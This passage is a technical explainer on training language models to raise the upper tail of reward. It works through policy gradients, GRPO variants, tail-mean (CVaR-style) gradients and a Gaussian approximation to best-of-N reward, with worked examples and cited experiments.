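# Training language models on the upper tail of reward instead of the mean

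## Policy gradients for mean reward, and what the mean leaves out

Upper-tail training is a form of reinforcement learning for language models. A language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, drawing each token at random from probabilities it computes. After training a model on large amounts of text, developers usually fine-tune it with reinforcement learning. The model answers each prompt several times, a function scores the answers, and an update makes the better answers more probable. The standard update raises the average score of the model's answers. Upper-tail training instead raises the scores of the best answers, such as the top quarter of those the model would give to a prompt.

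The upper tail matters because many systems now draw dozens or hundreds of answers to one prompt, score them all and return only the highest-scoring one. The average answer matters little in such systems. *What should post-training optimize?* (Li, Qian and Mou, 2026) derives an update for them that needs far fewer answers per prompt during training than the deployed system will draw.

### Policy, completion and reward

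Reinforcement learning treats the model as a *policy* $\pi_\theta$, where $\theta$ denotes the model's adjustable parameters. Given a prompt $x$, the policy assigns a probability $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ to every possible *completion* $y$, meaning one full response (many papers say "rollout"). This probability is the product of the probabilities of the completion's tokens, each conditional on the prompt and the tokens before it. The model has to sample a completion token by token, but it can compute the probability of an existing completion in one pass through the network, as Han and Hu (2026) point out in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*.

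A *reward* function $R(x, y)$ assigns a number to each completion. For open-ended requests, it is usually a reward model, a second network trained to predict which responses people prefer, and it can output any real number. For mathematics or code, it is often an automatic checker that returns 1 if the final answer is correct or the program passes its tests, and 0 otherwise.

The reward function stays fixed during training, so for a given prompt all the randomness in the reward comes from the policy. The *reward distribution* for a prompt is the distribution of rewards across completions sampled from the current model. *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (Ramasubramanian, Arora and colleagues, 2026) describes the policy as a generative model of rewards, which training changes by moving probability from some reward values to others. Mean-reward training uses only the mean of the reward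 distribution to decide where to move probability.

### The score-function gradient

For one prompt, the mean reward is

$$J(\theta; x) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, R(x, y).$$

The sum runs over far more completions than anyone could list, so training has to estimate its gradient from samples. Differentiating term by term gives $\sum_y R(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, which is not yet an average over sampled completions. The identity $\nabla \pi = \pi\, \nabla \log \pi$ makes it one:

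$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta; x) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, R(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[ R(x,y)\, S(x,y) \right].$$

Here $S(x,y) = \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the *score function*, the direction in parameter space that most quickly raises the log-probability of completion $y$. ("Score" is a statistical term here, unrelated to the grade.) We estimate the gradient by drawing $m$ completions, multiplying each one's score function by its reward, and averaging. The reward is only a multiplier, so we don't need to differentiate the reward model or the checker. This method goes back to Williams (1992), who named it REINFORCE in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*. The full training objective also averages over prompts.

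Used raw, this estimate is noisy. If every reward lies between 90 and 100, each sampled completion gets a strong push upwards, and the small differences that ought to steer the update make up only a small part of it. The usual remedy is to subtract a *baseline* $b$ from the reward. This leaves the expected gradient alone, because the score function averages to zero:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}[S(x,y)] = \sum_y \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \nabla_\theta \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0.$$

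A constant $b$ therefore contributes $b \cdot 0 = 0$. A random $b$ that is independent of the sampled completion, given the prompt, contributes $\mathbb{E}[b]\,\mathbb{E}[S]$, which is also zero. Independence matters because if $b$ equals the completion's own reward, the whole update vanishes. Williams proved that the gradient estimate is unbiased under this condition, but his analysis gave no reason to choose one baseline over another.

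A completion's *advantage*, $A_i$, is the number that multiplies its score function in the update. The update for one prompt has the form $\frac{1}{m}\sum_i A_i S(x, y_i)$, so changing the training objective can require changing only how the program computes $A_i$ from the $m$ rewards.

### GRPO, GRPO-Z and the KL penalty

With several completions per prompt, an obvious baseline for completion $i$ is the average reward of the others. Group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, uses something slightly simpler, the mean $\bar R$ of the whole group:

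$$A_i^{\text{GRPO}} = R_i - \bar R.$$

The group mean contains $R_i$, so it breaks the independence condition, but the effect is trivial. Han and Hu show that $R_i - \bar R$ equals the leave-one-out advantage times $(m-1)/m$, a constant that the learning rate can absorb. For example, if four completions have rewards 2, 4, 6 and 12, the group mean is 6 and the GRPO advantages are −4, −2, 0 and 6. The rewards of the first three completions average 4, so the last completion has a leave-one-out advantage of 8, and three quarters of that is its GRPO advantage of 6.

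GRPO-Z also divides by the group's standard deviation:

$$A_i^{\text{GRPO-Z}} = \frac{R_i - \bar R}{\operatorname{std}(R_1, \dots, R_m)}.$$

In the example, dividing by the standard deviation of about 3.74 gives advantages of −1.07, −0.53, 0 and 1.60. *DeepSeekMath* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced GRPO with this division included, and many papers call the version without it "Dr. GRPO". This report follows Li and colleagues, who use "GRPO" for the version with subtraction alone. The original algorithm also limits how far each token's probability can move when the program reuses a batch for several updates, but the limit has no effect on a batch's first update.

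Dividing by the standard deviation changes the relative weight of prompts, because each prompt has its own standard deviation. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) derives the effect for rewards of 0 and 1. Let $p$ be the probability that a completion is correct. With large groups, the objective is the average of $p$ over prompts if the mean is only subtracted, and the average of $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$ if the result is also divided by the standard deviation. The slope of that second function is $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which is 2 at $p = 0.5$ and about 4.6 at $p = 0.05$. Division therefore gives more relative weight to prompts that the model nearly always fails or nearly always solves. Within a single group, however, both advantages are linear in reward, so neither singles out the highest rewards. Completions 3 points above and 3 points below the group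 mean get multipliers of equal size and opposite sign.

Most training runs also hold the model near a *reference* policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, typically the model as it stood before reinforcement learning. The objective becomes

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}[R(x,y)] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})\Big], \qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right].$$

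The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is zero when the two policies agree and grows as the trained model concentrates on completions that the reference model would rarely produce. The *KL penalty* $\beta$ controls how strongly training discourages moving away from the reference model. According to *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025), the penalty is meant to limit drift in the model's language, forgetting of earlier skills, and over-optimization of an imperfect reward.

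The penalty can go in the reward or in the loss. In the reward, the program subtracts $\beta \log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ from each completion's grade and then proceeds as before, which gives the correct gradient when the completions come from the current model. In the loss, the program differentiates a sample estimate of the divergence directly. *DeepSeekMath* puts the penalty in the loss, and Shah and colleagues show that the resulting gradient is a biased estimate of the penalty's true gradient. If the sample estimate is the plain log-ratio, the penalty has no effect on the average gradient, because the derivative of $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ is the score function, whose average is zero.

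### Thresholds, tails and best-of-N

Describing the best completions takes a few more quantities, all defined for one prompt and the current model. Choose a fraction $\alpha$, say 0.25. The *threshold* $r$ is the reward that a fraction $\alpha$ of completions reach or exceed. Statisticians call it the $(1-\alpha)$-quantile, here the 75th percentile. The completions at or above the threshold form the *upper $\alpha$-tail*. Their average reward is the *tail mean*, and the standard deviation of their rewards is the *tail scale*:

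$$\mu = \mathbb{E}[R \mid R \ge r], \qquad \sigma^2 = \operatorname{Var}[R \mid R \ge r].$$

The tail scale measures spread only among the good completions. These definitions suit rewards that vary continuously. With rewards of 0 and 1, they can fail to separate good completions from poor ones. For example, if 10% of completions are correct and $\alpha = 0.25$, the threshold is 0, and every completion reaches it.

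The *best-of-N* value is the expected highest reward among $N$ independent completions. If their rewards are $R_1, \dots, R_N$, it is

$$V_N = \mathbb{E}\big[\max\{R_1, \dots, R_N\}\big].$$

The expected maximum reward over $N$ completions equals the mean reward at $N = 1$ and never falls as $N$ grows. Some authors call it max@k. When rewards are 0 or 1, it is *pass@k*, the probability that at least one of $k$ completions is correct. This equals $1 - (1-p)^k$, where $p$ is the probability that a single completion is correct. A model that solves a problem 5% of the time has a pass@20 of about 64%.

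Training directly for best-of-$N$ would ordinarily require about $N$ completions per prompt. This takes a lot of compute because training must cover many prompts, whereas a deployed system can generate many completions for a single prompt. Li and colleagues therefore study the case where $m$, the number of completions per prompt in training, is much smaller than $N$, the number at deployment.

### Two policies that the mean ranks the wrong way round

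Suppose that on some prompt, policy A's rewards are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and policy B's with mean −0.5 and standard deviation 1.5. For a normal distribution, both the tail mean and the best-of-N value equal the mean plus a constant times the standard deviation. The constant is about 1.27 for the mean of the best quarter. For best-of-N it is $c_N$, the expected maximum of $N$ standard normal draws, and $c_{128}$ is about 2.6.

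| Quantity | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean reward | 0 | −0.5 |
| Threshold for the best quarter | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| Tail mean, best quarter | 1.27 | 1.41 |
| Tail scale, best quarter | 0.49 | 0.74 |
| Best-of-2 | 0.56 | 0.35 |
| Best-of-4 | 1.03 | 1.04 |
| Best-of-128 | 2.6 | 3.4 |
| Share of completions above 3 | 0.13% | 0.98% |

A's mean reward is half a point higher than B's, and the reward threshold for its top quarter of completions is also higher. B still has the higher average within its top quarter, because its rewards extend further above its threshold. On best-of-N, B is slightly ahead at four samples and leads by 0.8 at 128. Extra spread can offset only a limited loss of mean, though, and if B's mean were below about −1.3, A would be ahead at 128 samples too.

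The same arithmetic explains why mean-reward training doesn't push a policy from A towards B. If training could adjust a policy's mean reward $a$ and standard deviation $s$ separately, changing $s$ would have no effect on the mean reward. But best-of-128 reward is roughly $a + 2.6s$, so increasing $s$ would raise it 2.6 times as much as increasing $a$ by the same amount. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) proved in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* that mean-reward training can even make the best responses exponentially rare while the average reward rises.

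For a single prompt with rewards of 0 and 1, the success probability $p$ fixes the whole reward distribution, and pass@k rises whenever $p$ does, so no such pair of policies exists. Mean reward and pass@k can then disagree only when they are averaged over prompts, because pass@k gives more weight to the prompts that the model seldom solves.

### When the tail is the right target

Training on the upper tail makes sense when the deployed system draws many completions per prompt and has a selector that can pick out a good one. Examples are programming with a reliable test suite and any service that ranks its candidates with a reward model before it replies.

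Mean reward matters least in a search for one excellent result. In *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026) keep training a model on the problem it is trying to solve, to find a single solution better than the best one known. Average performance has no value there because the model doesn't have to be dependable in a later deployment. They also warn that a policy trained for expected reward can settle on safe actions with good rewards and give up the risky ones that might lead to a discovery.

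When each user gets a single completion, with no selection among samples, the mean is the better target. If policies A and B each answer the prompt above once, A's answer has the higher reward about 61% of the time. B's answer has a reward below −2 in 16% of cases, against 2% for A. *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training* (Barakat, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) argues that single-answer quality often remains a hard requirement even where repeated sampling is possible. Drawing many samples is too slow or expensive for some deployments, some prompts have no reliable checker, and a system that normally retries may still need a dependable first answer to fall back on. Training for pass@k can lower pass@1, so a developer who needs both has to measure each one.

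## The gradient of the mean reward in the upper tail

Mean-reward training averages over every completion, so an update changes the completions' probabilities but not which ones are included. The tail mean is harder to differentiate because an update can also change which completions are in the tail. When an update makes good completions more common, the threshold $r$ rises and some completions drop out of the upper $\alpha$-tail. Once the gradient accounts for this, the multiplier on a completion in the tail is its excess over the threshold, $R - r$, instead of its reward $R$.

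### Differentiating the tail mean

Fix one prompt, and suppose for now that its rewards vary continuously, with probability density $f_\theta(u)$ at reward $u$. A fraction $\alpha$ of completions lies above the threshold:

$$\int_r^\infty f_\theta(u)\,du = \alpha.$$

Both $f_\theta$ and $r$ depend on the model's parameters, but $\alpha$ is a constant, so the derivative of the left side must be zero. That derivative has two parts, because the density above the threshold changes and the lower limit of the integral moves:

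$$\int_r^\infty \nabla_\theta f_\theta(u)\,du \;-\; f_\theta(r)\,\nabla_\theta r = 0.$$

The integral is the change in the probability of beating the current threshold, with $r$ held still. The score-function identity turns it into an average over completions, since $\nabla_\theta \mathbb{E}[h(R)] = \mathbb{E}[h(R)\,S]$ for any fixed function $h$ of the reward. Here $h$ is the indicator $\mathbf{1}\{R \ge r\}$, which equals 1 for completions in the tail and 0 for the rest. Solving for the threshold's own gradient gives

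$$\nabla_\theta r = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{1}\{R \ge r\}\,S\big]}{f_\theta(r)}.$$

Now differentiate the tail mean, $\mu = \frac{1}{\alpha}\int_r^\infty u\, f_\theta(u)\,du$, in the same way:

$$\nabla_\theta \mu = \frac{1}{\alpha}\left[\int_r^\infty u\,\nabla_\theta f_\theta(u)\,du \;-\; r\, f_\theta(r)\,\nabla_\theta r\right].$$

The last term is the boundary term. It accounts for the completions with reward $r$ that leave the tail as the threshold rises. The constraint says that $f_\theta(r)\,\nabla_\theta r$ equals $\int_r^\infty \nabla_\theta f_\theta(u)\,du$, so the boundary term is $r$ times an integral that we already have. Combining the two integrals turns $u$ into $u - r$:

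$$\nabla_\theta \mu = \frac{1}{\alpha}\int_r^\infty (u - r)\,\nabla_\theta f_\theta(u)\,du = \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{1}\{R \ge r\}\,(R - r)\,S\big].$$

The upper tail always contains a fixed amount of probability, $\alpha$. Suppose an update moves a small amount of probability $\delta$ from completions below the threshold reward $r$ to completions with reward $u$ above it. The same amount of probability then has to leave the tail, and it leaves from the bottom, where the reward is $r$. The tail's total reward rises by $\delta(u - r)$, and its average by $\delta(u-r)/\alpha$. Making a completion exactly at the threshold more probable gains nothing, because it replaces others with the same reward.

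The normal distribution provides a quick check of the formula. If rewards are normally distributed with mean $a$ and standard deviation $s$, the mean of the best quarter is $a + 1.27s$. Its derivatives with respect to $a$ and $s$ are therefore 1 and 1.27, and the formula gives these values. Li and colleagues use this expression as the linear part of their update and add a quadratic part for the tail scale.

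The formula comes from work on the lower tail. In finance, the *conditional value at risk* (CVaR) of an investment is the average of its worst outcomes, such as the worst 5%. *Optimizing the CVaR via Sampling* (Tamar, Glassner and Mannor, 2014) derived the gradient of the CVaR, which has $R \le r$ where the formula above has $R \ge r$. The proof assumes that the reward is continuous and bounded, and that the threshold, the tail mean and the log-probabilities all have bounded gradients.

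### Why the threshold is not an optional baseline

The $r$ in $R - r$ looks like the baseline of ordinary policy gradients, which a developer can choose freely. It isn't one. If we replace $r$ by some other number $b$ but keep the same tail, we get

$$\frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{1}\{R \ge r\}\,(R - b)\,S\big] = \nabla_\theta\mu + \frac{r - b}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{1}\{R \ge r\}\,S\big].$$

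In mean-reward training the extra term vanishes, because the score function averages to zero over all completions. Over the tail alone, its average is not zero but the gradient of the probability of beating the current threshold, $f_\theta(r)\nabla_\theta r$. If $b$ is too low, the estimated gradient therefore puts too much weight on raising the threshold, and if $b$ is too high, it puts too little. Drawing more completions doesn't remove this bias.

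Tamar and colleagues point out that the ordinary estimator, applied to the tail samples alone with no subtraction, is inconsistent, meaning that it doesn't converge to the true gradient however many samples it uses. They give an example where the error is arbitrarily large. Large errors can arise because adding 100 to every reward leaves the gradient of the tail mean unchanged but, with $b = 0$, adds $100/\alpha$ times the unwanted term to the estimate.

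The error changes the direction of the update as well as its size. Policy A in the earlier example has mean reward 0 and standard deviation 1. In the true gradient of its best quarter's mean, the component for the standard deviation is 1.27 times the component for the mean reward. Setting $b = 0$ makes the components nearly equal, at 1.85 for the standard deviation and 1.86 for the mean reward. If a large constant is then added to all rewards, the unwanted term dominates and the ratio falls to 0.67.

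This last case is the same as imitating the top samples. Imitation raises the log-probability of every completion in the tail with the same weight, however far its reward is above the threshold, so it follows the direction $\mathbb{E}[\mathbf{1}\{R \ge r\}\,S]$. By the formula for $\nabla_\theta r$, this direction raises the threshold. Imitating the best quarter therefore raises the 75th percentile of reward, which is $a + 0.67s$ for a normal distribution, and not the average of the best quarter.

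For example, suppose a group of twelve completions has a mean reward of 5. Nine have rewards of 6 or less, and the other three have rewards of 8, 10 and 14. With $\alpha = 0.25$, the tail consists of those three completions, and the estimated threshold is the lowest reward among them, 8.

| Reward | GRPO advantage | Tail-mean weight, $(R-r)/\alpha$ | Imitation weight, $1/\alpha$ |
|---|---|---|---|
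| 6 or less (nine completions) | 1 or less | 0 | 0 |
| 8 | 3 | 0 | 4 |
| 10 | 5 | 8 | 4 |
| 14 | 9 | 24 | 4 |

Subtracting a constant baseline $c$ from the column of tail-mean weights still leaves the expected gradient unchanged, by the usual argument, as long as $c$ is subtracted from every weight, including the zeros. The natural choice for $c$ is the column's average, 2.67 here, which gives the ten completions at or below the threshold a weight of $-2.67$ and the other two weights of 5.33 and 21.33.

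For any completion, $\mathbf{1}\{R \ge r\}(R - r)$ equals $\max(R, r) - r$, and the subtracted $r$ is the same for every completion, so it doesn't affect the gradient. The tail-mean gradient is therefore $1/\alpha$ times the ordinary mean-reward gradient of a floored reward, $\max(R, r)$. A program that already runs GRPO can raise every reward below $r$ to $r$ and then proceed as before. The floor has to follow $r$ as the policy improves. If it stayed fixed, training would optimize the average excess over an old threshold that nearly all completions would eventually exceed.

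### From the worst outcomes to the best

Earlier methods for optimizing conditional value at risk assumed that decisions don't affect the source of randomness. For example, an investor's choice of portfolio generally doesn't change the distribution of stock prices. In reinforcement learning, the policy determines which outcomes occur, so those methods don't apply. Tamar and colleagues proposed a sampling method that sorts the sampled rewards to find the threshold, then averages $(R - r)S$ over the samples beyond it.

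They tested the method on Tetris. Clearing one line earned 1 point, but clearing four at once earned 16, so a player could collect small rewards steadily or take the risk of building up the board for a big one. They trained two policies from the same partly trained parameters, one to maximize its average score and the other to maximize the average of its worst 5% of games, using 1,000 games per update. The second policy finished with a lower average score but higher scores in its worst games. It learned to avoid deep wells, which are narrow gaps that earn many points when filled but make the stack dangerously tall.

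Petersen, Mundhenk and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Symbolic Regression*, reversed the inequality to get a *risk-seeking* policy gradient, the same one derived above. They wanted a short formula that fits a set of data points, so only the best formula found during the search mattered. A small recurrent neural network wrote formulas one symbol at a time, much as a language model writes text, and each formula's reward rose towards 1 as its fit improved.

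The main experiment used 12 standard test formulas, with 100 runs for each and 2 million evaluated formulas per run. Each update drew 1,000 formulas and used only the best 5%, about 50 samples. For comparison, Petersen and colleagues trained the same network with the ordinary policy gradient, using a moving average of past rewards as the baseline, and with *priority queue training*, which keeps a list of the 10 best formulas found so far and raises their log-probabilities equally. They tuned the settings of each method separately, trying 81 combinations. A run counted as a success only if its best formula was algebraically identical to the target.

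| Target formula | Risk-seeking gradient | Imitating the 10 best | Ordinary gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x^6 + x^5 + x^4 + x^3 + x^2 + x$ | 100% | 93% | 1% |
| $\sqrt{x}$ | 96% | 21% | 5% |
| $\sin(x^2)\cos(x) - 1$ | 72% | 73% | 5% |
| $\log(x+1) + \log(x^2+1)$ | 35% | 41% | 3% |
| $2\sin(x)\cos(y)$ | 100% | 91% | 99% |
| $x^4 - x^3 + \frac{1}{2}y^2 - y$ | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average of all 12 | 83.6% | 75.2% | 46.7% |

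Nearly all of the 37-point gap between the risk-seeking and ordinary gradients comes from six of the formulas. On five others the ordinary gradient succeeded at least 96% of the time, and no method ever found the last one. Much of the benefit seems to come from concentrating on the best samples, whatever the method, since imitation closed more than three quarters of the gap and did slightly better than the risk-seeking gradient on two formulas. The comparison with imitation doesn't isolate the effect of the weight $R - r$, though, because the list of 10 also kept samples from much earlier in the run. Keeping old samples became a weakness when the reward for one of the formulas included random noise. Imitation's success then depended heavily on luck, while the risk-seeking gradient's success rate held steady.

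When the experiment's target was $\sqrt{x}$, the ordinary gradient finished with the higher average reward over all sampled formulas, but the risk-seeking gradient finished with the higher average over the best 5% and the better single formula. Under the ordinary gradient, the average of the best 5% stopped improving early in training.

This is good evidence that the tail-mean gradient works when the goal is one excellent result, but the conditions were unusually favourable. The network was trained on one problem at a time, and scoring a formula took little enough compute to allow 1,000 samples per update. A language model trains on thousands of prompts, often with 64 completions or fewer for each, so a 5% tail would hold about three completions.

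### Rewards of 0 or 1

The derivation assumed that rewards vary continuously. An automatic checker breaks this assumption badly, because huge numbers of completions tie.

Defining the tail mean as $\mathbb{E}[R \mid R \ge r]$ can make it discontinuous. In the earlier example, with $p = 0.1$ and $\alpha = 0.25$, every completion reaches the threshold of 0, so the tail mean equals the overall mean, 0.1. As $p$ rises past 0.25, the threshold becomes 1 and the tail mean jumps from 0.25 to 1. This jump makes the objective unsuitable for gradient-based training.

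The remedy is to define the tail mean as the average of the top $\alpha$ of quantiles. Luo and Delage (2026), in *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients*, use the lower-tail version of this definition. In effect, we line up all completions by reward and average exactly the best fraction $\alpha$, taking only as many of the tied completions as are needed to fill it. With rewards of 0 and 1, the correct completions fill a fraction $p$ of the line. If $p$ is below $\alpha$, they make up a share $p/\alpha$ of the best fraction, and incorrect ones fill the rest. If $p$ is above $\alpha$, they fill all of it. The tail mean is then

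$$\mu = \min\left(1, \frac{p}{\alpha}\right), \qquad \nabla_\theta\mu = \begin{cases} \dfrac{1}{\alpha}\nabla_\theta p & \text{if } p < \alpha, \\[2mm] 0 & \text{if } p > \alpha. \end{cases}$$

In the example, the tail mean is 0.4. The gradient formula from the continuous case gives the same answer without change. When $p < \alpha$, the threshold is 0, and the weight $(R - r)/\alpha$ is $1/\alpha$ for correct completions and 0 for incorrect ones. When $p > \alpha$, the threshold is 1, and every weight is 0.

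A second way of writing the tail mean explains why the formula survives. Rockafellar and Uryasev showed in 2000 that conditional value at risk is the solution of a small optimization problem, which for the upper tail reads

$$\mu = \min_b \left\{\, b + \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(R - b, 0)\big] \right\}.$$

The minimum is at $b = r$. A function is flat at its minimum, so a small change in the threshold has no first-order effect on $\mu$, and we can differentiate with $b$ fixed at $r$. The gradient is then $\frac{1}{\alpha}\mathbb{E}[\max(R - r, 0)\,S]$, and deriving it requires no density or boundary term. This argument fails only where the minimum isn't unique. For rewards of 0 and 1, that happens only at $p = \alpha$.

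When rewards are 0 or 1, training on the upper tail changes the size of the mean-reward gradient for a single prompt but not its direction. It multiplies the gradient by $1/\alpha$ if the model's success rate is below $\alpha$ and sets it to zero otherwise. With $\alpha = 0.25$, a prompt with a 10% success rate gets four times the usual update, and a prompt with a 30% success rate gets none. Training on a single prompt therefore stops once the success rate reaches 25%. Pass@16 is then already 99%, so a system that draws 16 completions and checks them has almost nothing left to gain, but a user who gets only one completion will still see a wrong answer 75% of the time.

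Tamar and colleagues suggested breaking ties between discrete rewards by adding a tiny amount of smooth noise, and considered the issue of little practical importance. Their Tetris scores were discrete and caused no trouble, but a Tetris game can end with many different scores, whereas a checker has only two outputs. Noise would make the continuous theory apply, but it wouldn't restore a useful gradient when $p > \alpha$, because rewards within the tail would differ only by the noise. Li and colleagues leave rewards of 0 and 1 to future work.

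### Targeting an interval of quantiles

The floored reward is a special case of a more general rule. Ren, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *RiskPO*, derive the gradient of the mean reward between any two quantiles. Let $a$ and $b$ be the rewards at quantile levels $\ell$ and $h$, for example the 20th and 80th percentiles. Their result is equivalent to

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}\big[R \mid a \le R \le b\big] = \frac{1}{h - \ell}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\big(\mathrm{clip}(R, a, b) - b\big)\,S\big],$$

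where $\mathrm{clip}(R, a, b)$ raises rewards below $a$ to $a$ and lowers rewards above $b$ to $b$. If $h = 1$, nothing lies above $b$, and the clipped reward becomes $\max(R, r)$, as before.

RiskPO uses this result to favour the *lower* tail. It puts extra weight on the range below the 20th percentile, gives normal weight to the range between the 20th and 80th, and ignores differences above that. To get more than two reward values, it groups questions into bundles of five and scores each bundle by its number of correct answers. On six difficult mathematics benchmarks, a model with 1.5 billion parameters averaged 46.7% correct on a single attempt after RiskPO training, compared with 40.4% after GRPO-Z. On two easier benchmarks, bundling raised the average from 65.8% to 68.3%.

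Ren and colleagues also tried the reverse, putting extra weight on the upper tail of bundle scores. This version was ahead for the first 50 training steps but then fell behind. It rose from 52% to 54% on the MATH benchmark, while the lower-tail version reached 56%. The upper-tail version's entropy, a measure of how widely the policy spreads its probability over completions, also dropped sharply.

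The upper tail in RiskPO's failed variant and the one in the preceding derivation belong to different distributions. RiskPO compares bundles drawn from across the training set, so its lower tail consists largely of hard questions and its upper tail of easy ones. The derivation compares completions of the same prompt. With rewards of 0 and 1, its tail mean puts weight on prompts that the model seldom solves, which are also the hard questions. RiskPO's lower-tail objective and the per-prompt upper-tail objective therefore both shift effort toward hard questions. The failed variant is closer to evidence against training only on what the model can already do than to evidence against training on the per-prompt upper tail.

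### The cost of ignoring most completions

Completions below the threshold take as much compute to generate as the others but have zero weight. In a group of 16 with $\alpha = 0.25$, the tail holds four completions. The lowest of them sets the estimated threshold, so it also has zero weight, and only three contribute to the gradient. Tamar and colleagues warned that the estimate has high variance when $\alpha$ is small, because it effectively averages over only a fraction $\alpha$ of the samples.

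For policy A, the part of the gradient that raises the mean $a$ has an expected value of 1 for both the mean reward and the tail mean, so the two estimates are directly comparable. The contribution of one completion has a variance of 2 for the mean reward, 9.4 for the mean of the best quarter, and 45 for the mean of the best 5%. An equally precise estimate therefore takes nearly five times as many completions for the best quarter, and more than twenty times as many for the best 5%. Subtracting the average weight from every completion lowers the variance for the best quarter from 9.4 to about 7.5. These numbers assume that the threshold is known, and estimating it from the same few completions adds error.

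Zero weights also discard information. A completion that just missed the threshold gets the same weight as one that was nonsense, even after centring. The lower-tail literature calls the reverse problem "blindness to success", because a policy that trains only on its worst outcomes never learns from its good ones. Luo and Delage note a related failure when all the rewards in the tail are equal. Every $R - r$ is then zero, so the gradient vanishes, as it does for a checker when $p > \alpha$.

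Researchers have tried two remedies for the lower tail. *Importance sampling* draws samples from a distribution that reaches the tail more often, then reweights them to correct for the change. In the Tetris experiments, it more than doubled the speed of convergence when the tail was the worst 1% and each update used 200 games. Luo and Delage instead add a second term that raises the individual quantiles making up the tail, using a method that learns from all the samples. This method needs a learned estimate of the quantiles of future reward at each step, whereas GRPO is appealing partly because it needs no such *value model*.

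## Best-of-N reward written as tail mean plus tail scale

Raising the tail mean is not always the best way to raise best-of-N reward. Policy A from the earlier example has normally distributed rewards with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Suppose the rewards of another policy, C, are also normally distributed, but with mean −0.8 and standard deviation 1.5. C has a lower tail mean than A over the best quarter of rewards, 1.11 against 1.27, but a higher expected best-of-128 reward, 3.1 against 2.6.

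A narrower tail would fix the ranking. For normally distributed rewards, best-of-128 reward equals the average of the best 1.2% of completions. But a training group of 64 completions contains, on average, less than one completion from that range. Li and colleagues keep a wide tail, such as the best quarter, and add a second statistic, the tail scale $\sigma$. Their approximation is

$$V_N \approx \mu + \tilde c_N\, \sigma,$$

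where $\tilde c_N$ is a number that depends only on $N$ and $\alpha$. The tail mean gives the level of the good completions, and the tail scale indicates how much higher the best of many would be. Both have gradients, so training can raise the whole expression.

### The Gaussian-tail assumption

A small group of completions contains no direct information about rewards higher than any in the group. Extrapolating to a larger $N$ therefore requires an assumption about the shape of the tail. Li and colleagues assume that the upper $2\alpha$ of rewards follows a Gaussian (normal) curve. Let $r_{2\alpha}$ be the reward that a fraction $2\alpha$ of completions reach or exceed, with $\alpha$ below 0.5. For every prompt and every setting of the model's parameters, there must be numbers $a$ and $s$ such that the reward density is

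$$f_\theta(u) = \frac{1}{s}\,\phi\!\left(\frac{u - a}{s}\right) \quad \text{for all } u \ge r_{2\alpha},$$

where $\phi$ is the standard normal density. Below $r_{2\alpha}$ the rewards can have any distribution, as long as $\mathbb{E}[R^4]$ stays below some fixed bound. So $a$ and $s$ describe the curve that fits the tail, and they need not equal the mean and standard deviation of all the rewards.

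With $\alpha = 0.25$, the assumption covers the upper half of the rewards. Half of the curve's probability must then lie above $r_{2\alpha}$, so $a$ is the median reward. The rewards above the median must look like the right half of a bell curve, but those below it can have any distribution.

The assumption covers the best $2\alpha$ of rewards, although the statistics use only the best $\alpha$, because a threshold estimated from a few completions can come out too low. The margin makes it likely that the selected rewards still come from the Gaussian part.

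### Deriving the approximation

Let $Z$ be a standard normal variable, $\Phi$ its cumulative distribution function, and $z = \Phi^{-1}(1-\alpha)$ the value that $Z$ exceeds with probability $\alpha$. Under the assumption, rewards in the upper $\alpha$-tail have the same distribution as $a + sZ$ given $Z \ge z$. Two constants describe that truncated normal distribution:

$$\lambda = \mathbb{E}[Z \mid Z \ge z] = \frac{\phi(z)}{\alpha}, \qquad \delta = \operatorname{Var}[Z \mid Z \ge z] = 1 + z\lambda - \lambda^2.$$

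The formula for $\lambda$ holds because $\int_z^\infty u\,\phi(u)\,du = \phi(z)$. The one for $\delta$ follows from integration by parts, which gives $\mathbb{E}[Z^2 \mid Z \ge z] = 1 + z\lambda$. The tail statistics are therefore

$$\mu = a + \lambda s, \qquad \sigma = \sqrt{\delta}\, s,$$

and solving for the curve's parameters gives $s = \sigma/\sqrt{\delta}$ and $a = \mu - \lambda\sigma/\sqrt{\delta}$. If every reward followed the curve, the expected highest of $N$ would be $a + c_N s$, where $c_N$ is again the expected maximum of $N$ standard normal draws. Substituting for $a$ and $s$,

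$$a + c_N s = \mu + \frac{c_N - \lambda}{\sqrt{\delta}}\,\sigma, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \tilde c_N = \frac{c_N - \lambda}{\sqrt{\delta}}.$$

The difference $c_N - \lambda$ is the distance from the tail mean up to the expected maximum, in units of $s$. Dividing by $\sqrt{\delta}$ converts it to units of the tail scale.

Real rewards follow the curve only above $r_{2\alpha}$, and Li and colleagues prove that the resulting error is small:

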